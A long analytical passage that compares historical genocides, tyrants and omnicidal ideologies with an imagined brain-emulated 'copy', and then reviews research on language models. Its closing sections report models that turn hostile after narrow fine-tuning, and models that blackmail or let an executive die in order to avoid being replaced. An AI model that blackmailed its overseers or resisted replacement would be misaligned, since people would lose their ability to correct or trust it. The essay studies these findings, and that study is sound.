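The British settled Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. Settlers and Aboriginal people fought over land in the 1820s, and some settlers called openly for extermination, but the governor preferred removal. By the mid-1830s the colony had shipped nearly all the survivors, about 200 people, to a smaller island, where most of them died. In 1851 the governor of California told the legislature to expect a war that would end only when the Indians were extinct. The Native population there fell from about 150,000 to about 30,000 in the quarter-century after 1846. The historian Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide*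 (2016), counted roughly 9,500 to 16,000 killings among these losses, many by militias whose expenses the state paid.

In 1904 the Herero of what is now Namibia rose against German rule and killed more than a hundred settlers. General Lothar von Trotha defeated them and drove them into the desert. He then ordered his men to shoot any Herero man who remained in German territory and to drive out the women and children. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, but most of the Herero died, in the desert or later in camps.

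The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had given no such provocation. Their law forbade killing. When about 900 Māori arrived in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of the perhaps 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 were alive. One of the conquerors later explained that they had acted according to custom. This is the most disturbing of the four cases for anyone who hopes that being harmless would protect people from a stronger agent.

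Descendants of all four peoples are alive today, so none of these conquerors killed everyone. The conquerors also all wanted land, which the copy might not. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers who come for land have a reason to get rid of the people living on it, while colonists who come for labour have a reason to keep them.

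Powerful groups have often had reasons to keep weaker ones alive. The Hudson's Bay Company traded with the Cree and other peoples of northern Canada for two centuries and needed them to trap beavers. In 1900, fewer than 200,000 Britons ruled nearly 300 million Indians and taxed them rather than killing them, much as Thompson's patient superintelligence taxes its zinc miners. Rome gave citizenship to almost every free person in its empire in 212. But subjects could still die in enormous numbers even when their rulers benefited from keeping the population alive. Millions of Indians starved in the famines of the late nineteenth century while the railways carried grain to the ports.

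The Herero case fits this pattern less well. The German governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected to extermination because the colony needed the Herero as cattle herders and labourers. Trotha knew this and went ahead, and the settlers soon complained that they had no labourers. Hatred and the habits of war were enough to make him kill people whose labour his own side needed.

Nobody can calculate a reliable rate at which much stronger groups destroy weaker ones. The result depends on how encounters are counted. California was home to scores of separate peoples, so what happened there could count as one case or as a hundred. Four exterminations in 20 encounters would be a rate of 20%, but the same four in 400 would be 1%. The record is also incomplete. Historians tend to write about massacres, not about the many times a strong group met a weak one and nothing much happened, while some peoples may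 have died out without leaving anyone to report it. Disease killed so many that it is often impossible to say how far the conquerors meant a people to disappear. The encounters also weren't independent, because colonists copied what they had heard about in other colonies.

### Rulers whom nobody could stop

Conquerors usually answered to a government at home, but some rulers have answered to almost nobody. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised the estimate to 262 million. Dictatorships accounted for nearly all of these killings, and Rummel concluded that the more unchecked power a government has, the more people it kills.

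Rummel's critics think his totals are much too high. He collected published estimates, reliable or not, and worked out a figure between the highest and lowest, so one wild exaggeration could raise the result. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked his numbers for Yugoslavia and found them badly inflated. For the Soviet Union, Rummel estimated 62 million deaths. The historian Timothy Snyder, using research in archives that opened after 1991, estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. The two estimates cover different years, but that can't explain most of the gap.

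Rummel is probably right that unchecked governments kill more people, even if his totals are much too high. It is less clear that power made the rulers worse. Men like Stalin got to the top by outmanoeuvring rivals in a violent party, so they were not a random sample of people. King Leopold II of Belgium is a more informative case, because he inherited his throne and had far more power in one country than in the other. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and he ruled much like other constitutional monarchs. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and burned villages to make people collect rubber. The population fell by an unknown number, quite possibly millions.

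The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses this comparison to argue that a ruler's behaviour depends on whom he has to please, since Leopold was the same man in both countries. But Leopold never visited the Congo, and he may have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, however much power he had over either. The copy's situation would resemble Leopold's in the Congo in both respects, because it would need nobody's support and most people would be strangers to it.

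Even the worst unchecked rulers have wanted subjects. Leopold wanted rubber from the Congo and had no interest in emptying it, which would have ruined him. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved around a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, but did so to build a new society out of the rest. Such rulers also lived in fear of plots, since a ruler who is free to kill anyone can still be afraid of his own guards. Much of the killing that Stalin and Pol Pot ordered was of people they suspected of treachery. An agent that really was secure would have less reason for purges than these men had.

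Absolute authority does not always lead to mass murder, either. Denmark's kings formally held it from the 1660s until 1848 without trying to exterminate any group of their subjects, although Danish planters kept slaves in the Caribbean for most of that time. Rummel's correlation between power and killing still allows the ruler's aims to matter a great deal.

### Grievance and the chance of revenge

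The pharmacist's copy might begin as property rather than as a ruler. Its owners could make it work without pay, erase its memories or switch it off whenever they liked. If it later escaped, it would have both a grievance and overwhelming power, a combination few people have had.

In 1804, the former slaves of Haiti had just driven out a French army whose commander had written home that he would have to kill all the black people of the mountains, men and women, and spare only children under twelve. Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, then ordered the killing of the white French people who remained. His soldiers killed between 3,000 and 5,000 of them, including women and children. They spared the Polish soldiers who had changed sides, some German settlers, and people with useful skills, such as doctors. Even in this massacre, the killers targeted one nation rather than all white people,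 and they had good reason to think that the French would come back and enslave them again.

After most emancipations, the freed people did not massacre their former owners. This was true of the roughly 800,000 people Britain freed in its colonies in the 1830s, the four million or so freed in the United States by 1865, and the roughly 700,000 freed in Brazil in 1888. But this is weaker evidence of forgiveness than it appears, because the former owners usually still controlled the police, the army and the land, so attacking them would have been close to suicidal.

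South Africa in 1994 is a better comparison. The black majority won control of the government after decades of legal discrimination and did not massacre the white minority. But white officers still held many senior army posts, and the economy depended on white-owned businesses. Nelson Mandela and others had also negotiated the change over several years, so neither side had to take what it wanted in a hurry. The contrast with Haiti suggests that people with a grievance are more dangerous if they expect their old masters to return. Owners who kept backups of the copy and talked about regaining control would give it the same reason to kill them that the French gave Dessalines.

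### What people do to other species

Our power over most animals is greater than any conqueror's power over other people, and it has been deadly. Biologists have listed roughly 900 species that have died out since 1500. Hardly anyone wanted them to die out, but people cleared forests, introduced rats and cats, or hunted animals for meat or fur, as they did the sea mink.

Deliberate extermination is much rarer. People have wiped out two viruses on purpose, smallpox by 1980 and the cattle disease rinderpest by 2011. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still kept samples of smallpox, and governments have repeatedly put off destroying them. Farmers in Tasmania wanted to get rid of the thylacine, a striped marsupial the size of a large dog, because they blamed it for killing sheep. The government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine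 died in Hobart's zoo in 1936, about two months after the government made the species protected. In all three cases, people thought the species was harming them.

People also spend money on animals that do nothing for them. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. American biologists caught all the remaining wild birds and bred them in zoos, which cost tens of millions of dollars. There are now more than 500. The condor is a large bald vulture, so it can't have appealed much to the instincts that respond to human faces. This supports Christiano's view that slight concern can be enough.

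The condor's rescue is limited comfort, however, because conservationists protect species rather than individuals. Someone could save humanity in the same way by keeping 500 people alive. That would not be extermination, but more than eight billion people would be dead. The rescue also began only when almost no condors were left, because most people hadn't been paying attention. The pharmacist's copy has a better reason than any condor biologist to care about particular individuals, but it knows only a few hundred people.

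### Whether humanity could become the outsiders

People with normal social instincts have exterminated outsiders, or tried to, often enough to show that those instincts don't rule it out. But the killers nearly always acted on behalf of their own group. The policemen went home to families in Hamburg, the Māori settled the Chathams with their relatives, and Dessalines was defending a nation. Loyalty to the group gave them much of their reason to kill, but it also limited whom they killed, because the group had to survive to enjoy the land or safety they were killing for.

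A single copy of the pharmacist has no such group outside humanity, and it would need one to kill all of humanity for the sake of its own side. That group could be other copies, or it could be animals or digital minds if the copy came to care about them more than about us.

A shared past would not necessarily prevent mass killing. The chimpanzees at Gombe killed their former companions. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and had often intermarried, and some people killed neighbours they had known all their lives. The copies would differ from ordinary people more than Hutu differed from Tutsi, since they would live a thousand times faster and have no bodies. But they would also remember being human, and each would love the pharmacist's sister.

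People's weakness might not protect them either. After the war Otto Ohlendorf, whose unit had murdered tens of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, wrote to his wife that they had faced demons engaged in a struggle against Germany, and asked "what else could we have done?" The Jews of Germany had been less than 1% of its population and had no army. The killers still saw them as a deadly threat, and the doctorates at Wannsee suggest that education did not prevent this belief. A very capable agent should be better at judging who could hurt it, but it might not use that ability, because people are often least careful with the beliefs that excuse what they already want to do.

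If a million copies came to see humans as outsiders, most of them might still refuse to hurt anyone. In Rwanda most Hutu men refused, or at least stayed away, but this made little difference to the victims. Straus's rough calculation suggests that a small group may have done most of the killing. The prisoners he interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they accounted for about a quarter of the 500,000 deaths, and some 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and enthusiasts must have killed the rest. The prisoners may have understated what they did, but even if ordinary participants' true share was twice as large, the small group still did half of the killing. The great majority of adults attacked nobody, but they could not, or did not, stop those who did.

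## People and groups who have wanted humanity to end

Almost all the killers in the historical record wanted their own side to live, but a few people have said they wanted everyone to die, and some of them went on to kill. These people had human brains, so human drives can produce a motive to exterminate humanity. Whether the pharmacist's copy could develop this motive depends on how these people developed it and whether an ordinary, decent person could do so in the same way.

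In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) argues that researchers have studied dangerous weapons and neglected the people who might use them. Torres imagines one world where nearly everyone can get weapons powerful enough to destroy it, and another where a quarter of the population can get the only such weapon. The second world might not be safer if everyone in the first were a pacifist. Torres's list of dangerous agents includes apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists, individuals with their own reasons, and superintelligence. Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) separates such agents' motives from their goals, and extinction is only one of the four goals it considers. This distinction matters because many of the people on such lists wanted a catastrophe that they or their friends would survive.

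### Prophecy, rage and love of nature

Members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, had prophesied that a war would end civilization and that his followers would then build a better one. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) and concluded that the sect had moved from expecting the apocalypse to trying to start it.

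Asahara also taught that murder could be a kindness. He took a Tibetan Buddhist idea about guiding a dying person to a better rebirth and used it to justify killing people, who he said would only accumulate bad karma if they lived. One of the attackers had spent his career saving lives as a heart surgeon.

Most people who expect the end of the world do nothing to hasten it, and many don't mean extinction. The social psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that some mean the collapse of civilization, or a transformation that leads to utopia. The copy may not believe in karma, but it could reach a similar conclusion without religion. It woke up after a brain scan with all its memories, so if it kept scans of everyone else, it might think that destroying their bodies did them no great harm, though many of them would disagree.

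Some people have wanted humanity to end out of rage. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that mankind should die and that no one should survive. He also wrote that he wanted to leave a lasting impression on the world, which would be impossible if no one survived. People in this state may want incompatible things, and it is hard to know how seriously to take any one of them.

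Harris planned the attack for about a year, so Byrnes's suggestion that anger fades like hunger doesn't hold, at least for someone who keeps finding new reasons to be angry.

Some environmentalists have wanted humanity gone for the sake of other species. The Gaia Liberation Front, a tiny group that published its views online in the 1990s, said the Earth could be free only if humans became extinct. The Finnish ecologist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if he could press a button that would kill millions of people, though he wanted a much smaller human population rather than extinction.

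The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to end, but it asks people to stop having children and opposes killing anyone. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* classes both it and Islamic State as groups that are willing to end the world but lack the technology. This seems wrong about the movement, and also about Islamic State, which expected its own side to win the final battle.

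A person who loves forests and watches people cut them down for decades may come to see people in general as the enemy. The copy's care for animals could turn it against people in the same way, even if it didn't hate them at first.

### From compassion to extinction

Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. The philosopher David Benatar gives the best-known argument for this in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, Benatar says, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. He concludes that never existing avoids something bad and loses nothing. One objection is that if absent pain can be good without being good for anyone, absent pleasure can presumably be bad in the same way.

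Benatar would like humanity to die out through having fewer children. He doesn't think his argument justifies killing, because people who already exist usually have an interest in staying alive. Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, is the more extreme view that all sentient life should end. Its followers disagree about whether anyone may bring this about by force.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and hurt four other people, according to The Week's *Bombing of fertility clinic blamed on 'antinatalist'*. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his belief that people should not be born without their consent and that "non-existence is best". According to ASIS International, the FBI said he argued in his writings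 that having children only exposes more people to suffering and death.

OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility clinic* (2025) quotes a recording in which the bomber allegedly called himself "anti-life". Investigators had not said why he chose that clinic or whether he meant to die. The man they accused of helping him died in custody in June 2025, so no trial has tested the official account.

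The FBI also spoke of "nihilistic ideations", which is an odd description of these beliefs because a nihilist thinks nothing matters. Someone who thinks nobody should be born because they will suffer believes that suffering matters enormously. Bartkus may have acted mostly out of despair, and a person who wants to die may find it comforting to think that nobody should live. But the reasoning in his writings starts from concern for other people, which the pharmacist shares.

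### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers worked out a version of this reasoning long before efilism. Traditional utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians give happiness no weight and aim only for the least suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, under negative utilitarianism, a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to do it. He called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the example showed that the theory was wrong. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for a theory of his own in 1955.

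Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism has much the same problem. Suppose that an agent has three choices, with invented numbers:

| Choice | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone painlessly and create happier beings | 200 | 60 | 140 |

A negative utilitarian would kill everyone without replacing them, because that gives the least suffering, and would do so even if the suffering in the first row were 1 instead of 40. A traditional utilitarian would kill everyone and replace them. If extinction without replacement were impossible, only the negative utilitarian would leave people alone. Knutsson concludes that Smart's example is no reason to prefer the traditional theory. That is a fair point about the two theories, but an agent that followed either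 of them could still kill everyone.

Defenders of both theories say that killing everyone would rarely be the best choice in practice. Killing only humans would leave more room for wild animals, most of which die young and often painfully. Even if all animals died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Humans might also learn to reduce the suffering of animals, or of beings elsewhere in the universe, though they might instead spread suffering to other planets. Knutsson adds that anyone with unusual values has strong tactical reasons to compromise with other people.

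These replies work much better for a weak agent than for the copy. An agent that could kill every animal on Earth and then monitor the planet would not need to worry about what might evolve there, and an agent that nobody could oppose would gain little from compromise.

Another defence is that good utilitarians should train themselves to follow ordinary rules, such as not killing people, because they will make fewer mistakes that way. Knutsson finds this unconvincing because, under the theory, killing everyone would still be right in some cases. A utilitarian might also think she should set the rules aside and calculate the consequences precisely because the stakes are so high.

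People can also revise the theory. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) proposes a negative utilitarianism that counts frustrated needs instead of pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. These needs include control over one's own life as well as freedom from suffering, and killing someone who wants to live takes that control away. Approval Reward would push the copy toward a similar revision.

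Knutsson would accept more of the original conclusion than most people would. He argues that killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. He also says he has never had an experience he would call positive, and that at the high points of his life he has mostly felt relief. If all experience is like that, there is no happiness to lose by ending it. Most people would say their lives include real pleasure, but the copy might have less of it than the pharmacist had, because it has no body and can't have a normal conversation with anyone it loves. An agent that found its own existence bleak might wrongly conclude that other people's lives were bleak too.

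The argument from suffering supports extinction only if happiness doesn't count. In Byrnes's formula, an agent moved by sympathy alone would rather force people into bliss than kill them. If the agent counted misery but not pleasure, it would consider a dead friend as good an outcome as a blissful one, and death might be easier to bring about.

Very few people who accept such theories seem inclined to act on them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of why I'm not a negative utilitarian* lists several academics with negative-utilitarian sympathies. Two of them, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, also appear on Knutsson's list of philosophers who have endorsed Smart's kind of objection, so they are drawn to the theory but still recoil from what it implies. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists' opinions had little effect on their behaviour. That looked like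 bad news when the opinions were kind, but it protects people when they favour extinction. The pharmacist would probably recoil too, but it is less clear that her copy still would after a thousand years of thinking about suffering that it could stop.

### Making way for better minds

Some people think humanity should eventually give way to something better. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, asks why we shouldn't step down if wiser and happier beings could take our place. He imagines genetically improved people first and then artificial minds, until every light in the night sky is a blissful robot. Knutsson, who translated the passage, says he knows of no case in which Tännsjö has defended killing anyone to bring this about, and that Tännsjö may have a slow and peaceful replacement in mind.

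Other defenders of succession by AI mostly mean something peaceful too. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would take over as children do from ageing parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods that train AI by reward, has argued that people should prepare for this succession rather than resist it. Hugo de Garis comes closer to accepting mass death. He leaned towards building godlike machines, even though he predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a war between supporters and opponents of building them would kill billions.

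None of them wants people dead for its own sake. But a peaceful succession requires people's consent, and most people would presumably refuse to stop having children so that robots could have the solar system. An agent that was sure the robots' lives would be better might then regard every year of delay as a terrible waste. In the table, each year spent in the first row instead of the third reduces happiness minus suffering by 80 units.

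A wider moral circle could make an agent more likely to want humanity to end. People usually say a human matters more than a squirrel because humans are more intelligent or capable of richer experiences. If that is the reason, a being that surpassed us in the same ways would matter more than we do. An agent that cared about all minds in proportion to their abilities might disregard our losses, as engineers planning a dam disregard the losses to squirrels in the valley. It could have seemed kind until then, because it would agree with us that hospitals are good and kicking puppies is wrong.

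One answer is that all beings above a certain level count equally. Superior minds would then count for no more than we do, but an agent that wanted as many beings above that level as possible might still replace people with billions of minds that barely exceed it. Another answer is to improve the people who already exist, though this might take longer than replacing them.

The pharmacist has a simpler answer. She would not give up her sister for a better mind or for an improved replica. This partiality is a poor basis for impartial ethics, but it probably protects humanity better than any ranking of minds. It is also the part of the copy's character most likely to be criticized in a very long course of moral philosophy.

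### What people say in surveys

Psychologists have surveyed the public to find out how common these wishes are. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) measured the "need for chaos", a desire to destroy the established order and begin again. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things." The average among 1,004 American adults was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the same as answering 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A minority scored much higher.

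In a 2025 Verasight poll of 1,000 Americans, 14% agreed that American society "should be burned to the ground", including 4% who agreed strongly (*About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down*). Another survey asked people whether they fantasized about a natural disaster that would wipe out most of humanity so that a small group could start again (reported in ArcaMax, 2025).

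Even this fantasy leaves survivors, and the person having it probably expects to be one of them. Petersen and colleagues think people high in need for chaos want to raise their own status by upsetting the order that keeps them down. They found that need for chaos was most strongly linked to feeling that one has personally lost status, which nobody could regain if everyone were dead. PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* quotes researchers who classed about 20% of people as high in need for chaos, but thought many of these people wanted to rebuild institutions without violence.

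In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people and one that killed everyone. Among those who ranked the three in that order from best to worst, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and everyone dying was worse than the difference between nobody and 80% dying. The figure was 44% when the victims were zebras, and 77% when human survival would lead to a wonderful future.

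The 23% mostly reflects sympathy for the victims, since the first step kills four times as many people as the second. An agent with the same feelings would therefore be very reluctant to kill billions of people, but might not treat the survival of the last few million as especially important. Participants who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51 in the American sample. Pessimism about the future may therefore weaken one reason for keeping humanity going.

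In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. "Good" was the answer of 6.5% and 6.8% of people in two American samples and 9.1% in a Chinese sample, or about 42 of 579 people in total. If the same share of the world's population really wanted everyone dead, there would be more than 500 million such people, and there would presumably be more evidence of them.

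Some of the 42 may not have meant it, since a few people in any survey answer carelessly or as a joke. In a 2013 poll, 4% of Americans said that shape-shifting reptiles control the world. Coleman and colleagues removed people who failed an attention test, including 59 of the 202 they recruited in China, but such tests don't catch everyone. Others may have meant it because they were concerned for the planet or imagined humanity ending through falling birth rates.

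Thinking an outcome would be good is also very different from being willing to cause it. Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if they could, and all such people would answer "good". If 7% of people give that answer, only one in 70,000 of them would be willing to do it. The survey results would be almost the same if nobody were willing, so we can't use them to tell whether the true number is one in a million or zero.

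### Whether people lacked the desire or the means

Torres suggests asking whether someone would press a "doomsday button", a test that *Who shapes global risk* also describes. Few of the people in this section clearly would. Harris might have pressed it, if we believe his journal, and so might members of the Gaia Liberation Front and some efilists. Asahara and Linkola wanted some people to survive. Nobody has a reliable count, but people who have left good evidence of wanting every human dead are extremely rare.

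*Error and Terror* warns of a future in which almost anyone could have such a button. It estimates that 4% of people are sociopaths, which would be about 296 million. That figure is a poor estimate of how many people would press the button, because callous people usually harm others for personal gain, and pressing it would kill them too.

Probably so few people have tried because few want to. Doctors and pilots have as much opportunity to kill strangers as the pharmacist does, and hardly any of them use it. But this evidence could miss someone who wanted everyone dead and saw no point in killing only a few hundred people. Those who did try failed because they lacked the ability. Aum had money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted a catastrophe, and it still killed only a tiny fraction of one city. Our survival so far is not further evidence that the desire is rare, because if anyone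 had had both the desire and the means, nobody would be left to study the question.

People who want everyone dead also have to accept dying themselves, or living alone in a world without food or electricity. That may be why they so often want to die too. Harris killed himself, and Bartkus died in his own attack. The copy could keep running after killing everyone, so it could act on a theory about suffering or better minds without being suicidal. Nobody knows how many people would accept such a theory if they could survive acting on it.

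## Language models trained on human writing as a partial test

Researchers can't give a person the power to kill everyone and watch what happens, but they can put a language model through thousands of invented situations and read everything it writes. But a model is only a partial stand-in for the pharmacist's copy, because it imitates people who feel sympathy, pride and resentment without having their drives.

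### Imitating people who care

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The penalty for each word is

penalty = −ln q

where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a story reads "When she heard that Zoe had failed, she felt", and the model gives "awful" a probability of 0.6 and "pleased" a probability of 0.1. If the next word is "awful", the penalty is about 0.5. If it is "pleased", the penalty is about 2.3, and training makes the model more likely to write "pleased" in similar places. Zoe's welfare doesn't appear in the formula, whereas in Byrnes's formula for the brain, her failure is itself painful to a friend and pleasant to an enemy. A model can therefore learn to write as a loving sister or as a murderer, and training favours whichever fits the text.

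Later training turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that this training adjusts a human-like "Assistant", one of many characters the model could already simulate after the first stage. The Assistant becomes more helpful and less harmful, but on this view the model is still simulating a character. If that is right, a kind answer is good evidence about the character but weaker evidence about what the model would do if something made it switch to another one.

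In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says imitation explains why language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. One camp sees this as reason to hope that researchers can make powerful AI safe. The other replies that the behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes says "Beats me" about which camp is right. He doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence, so he feels unable to join the debate. Experiments can at least show how brittle present models' good behaviour is.

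It is hard to tell from language models whether the copy's kindness would fade with time. Developers usually stop training a model when they release it, so it doesn't unlearn kindness that brings no reward. The copy might, after living for decades without needing anyone.

### Bad advice and hostile answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of further training could make a well-behaved model hostile. They trained models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic ways in conversations unrelated to code, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One model advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

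In two control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on flawed code presented as teaching material. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also reports the second result. Flawed code therefore isn't enough to cause hostility. A person who hides flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security course is probably a teacher. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one explanation along these lines, in which the model infers from its training examples what kind of author it is imitating.

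Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

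In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model judged between 17% and 35% of each model's 240 answers to be misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 (0.4%) after training on good advice.

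These percentages depend on how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the rate for the same answers. It adds that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training examples. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. Many teams have reproduced the effect, but it may be less stable than the first reports suggested.

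Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and found that it wasn't broadly hostile before they gave it bad advice. It scored 7% for misalignment, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After the bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the normal version did. This result is evidence against the possibility that the models were hostile all along and that safety training had been hiding it.

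### The villain in the text

Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into patterns, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas, and looked for patterns that had become stronger after the bad training. They called the most important one a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original model, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the hostile models, those models became less malicious. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, included references to playing a "bad boy persona" in that reasoning after training that rewarded bad answers. In its plain-language account, OpenAI concludes that the training strengthens a misaligned persona.

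Later work mostly supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that models given bad training in four unrelated subjects shared a set of internal patterns that existed before that training. Blocking these patterns during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training raised the rate as high as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how well a model would answer particular questions after the training from its internal activity beforehand.

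Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant patterns, and found stories about villains, domination and agents causing harm. That fits the idea that the model learned the character from human writing. But models trained on those documents did not reliably become hostile, while models trained on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human writing had little effect unless the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Training on stories about villains therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model hostile. The model may have to be trained to answer as a villain, or AI-written text may have some unidentified property that produces the effect.

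It is also unclear why a model becomes generally villainous instead of learning only to give bad car advice. *Follow the Gradient* cites work arguing that the general solution is more stable and fits the training examples better than the narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open.

### Whether a hostile answer shows a hostile motive

A language model's hostile answer is much weaker evidence of what it wants than a person's would be. If a person calmly said that humans should be slaves, most of us would take it as a sign of what she wanted, because people usually have to live with what they say and have feelings that go with it. The same model may answer a question maliciously once and give ordinary advice when asked again. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the hostility that training on flawed code had produced,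 although the problem with answer lengths in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to check that result. People can change their minds quickly too, but it would be surprising if giving 200 good answers about something else had ended Eric Harris's hatred of mankind.

The content of the answers also suggests a stock villain more than a considered wish for everyone's death. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the patterns that caused misalignment involved seeking power and control. Strengthening one of them produced the declaration "One world, one people, all worshipping me", a goal that requires living people. Other answers recommended crimes or prescribed how men and women should behave. Human villains say such things in stories, and writers with normal social instincts invented many of those villains. We can't infer how often people want humanity dead from how often a model imitates a character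 who does.

A model imitating a villain could still do a great deal of damage if it controlled real machines and played the part consistently, even though it felt no hatred. These experiments are therefore a good reason to be careful with language models, but they are weak evidence that the pharmacist's copy would turn against people.

They do suggest watching for whether a small change in the copy's behavior comes with a large change in its character. This can happen with the character a model plays, and something similar might happen to a person who starts doing things she once thought only bad people did. But the pharmacist's sympathy and pride would make acting like a villain unpleasant to her from the start, while the model has no comparable drive to make it stop.

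### Harm in the service of a goal

A better test of motive is whether a model will hurt someone to get something. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the researchers gave a model a job in a fictional company and access to its emails. The model then learned that the company planned to replace it or had aims that conflicted with the model's own. In one scenario, the model also had evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

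In a more extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and some did. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". A model might also cancel the alert by mistake, thinking that it was sending help. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes such mistakes by counting a death against the model only if the model understood what it was doing and did it in service of another goal. The rule measures willingness to kill as a means, the kind of motive a paperclip maker would have, so a model could score badly without any ill will towards the executive.

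Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. The company thinks the behaviour mainly came from the first stage of training, and that later training failed to discourage it because most of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In a post quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". If so, the blackmail partly reflected what people have written about machines, which is not where the pharmacist's brain got its drives.

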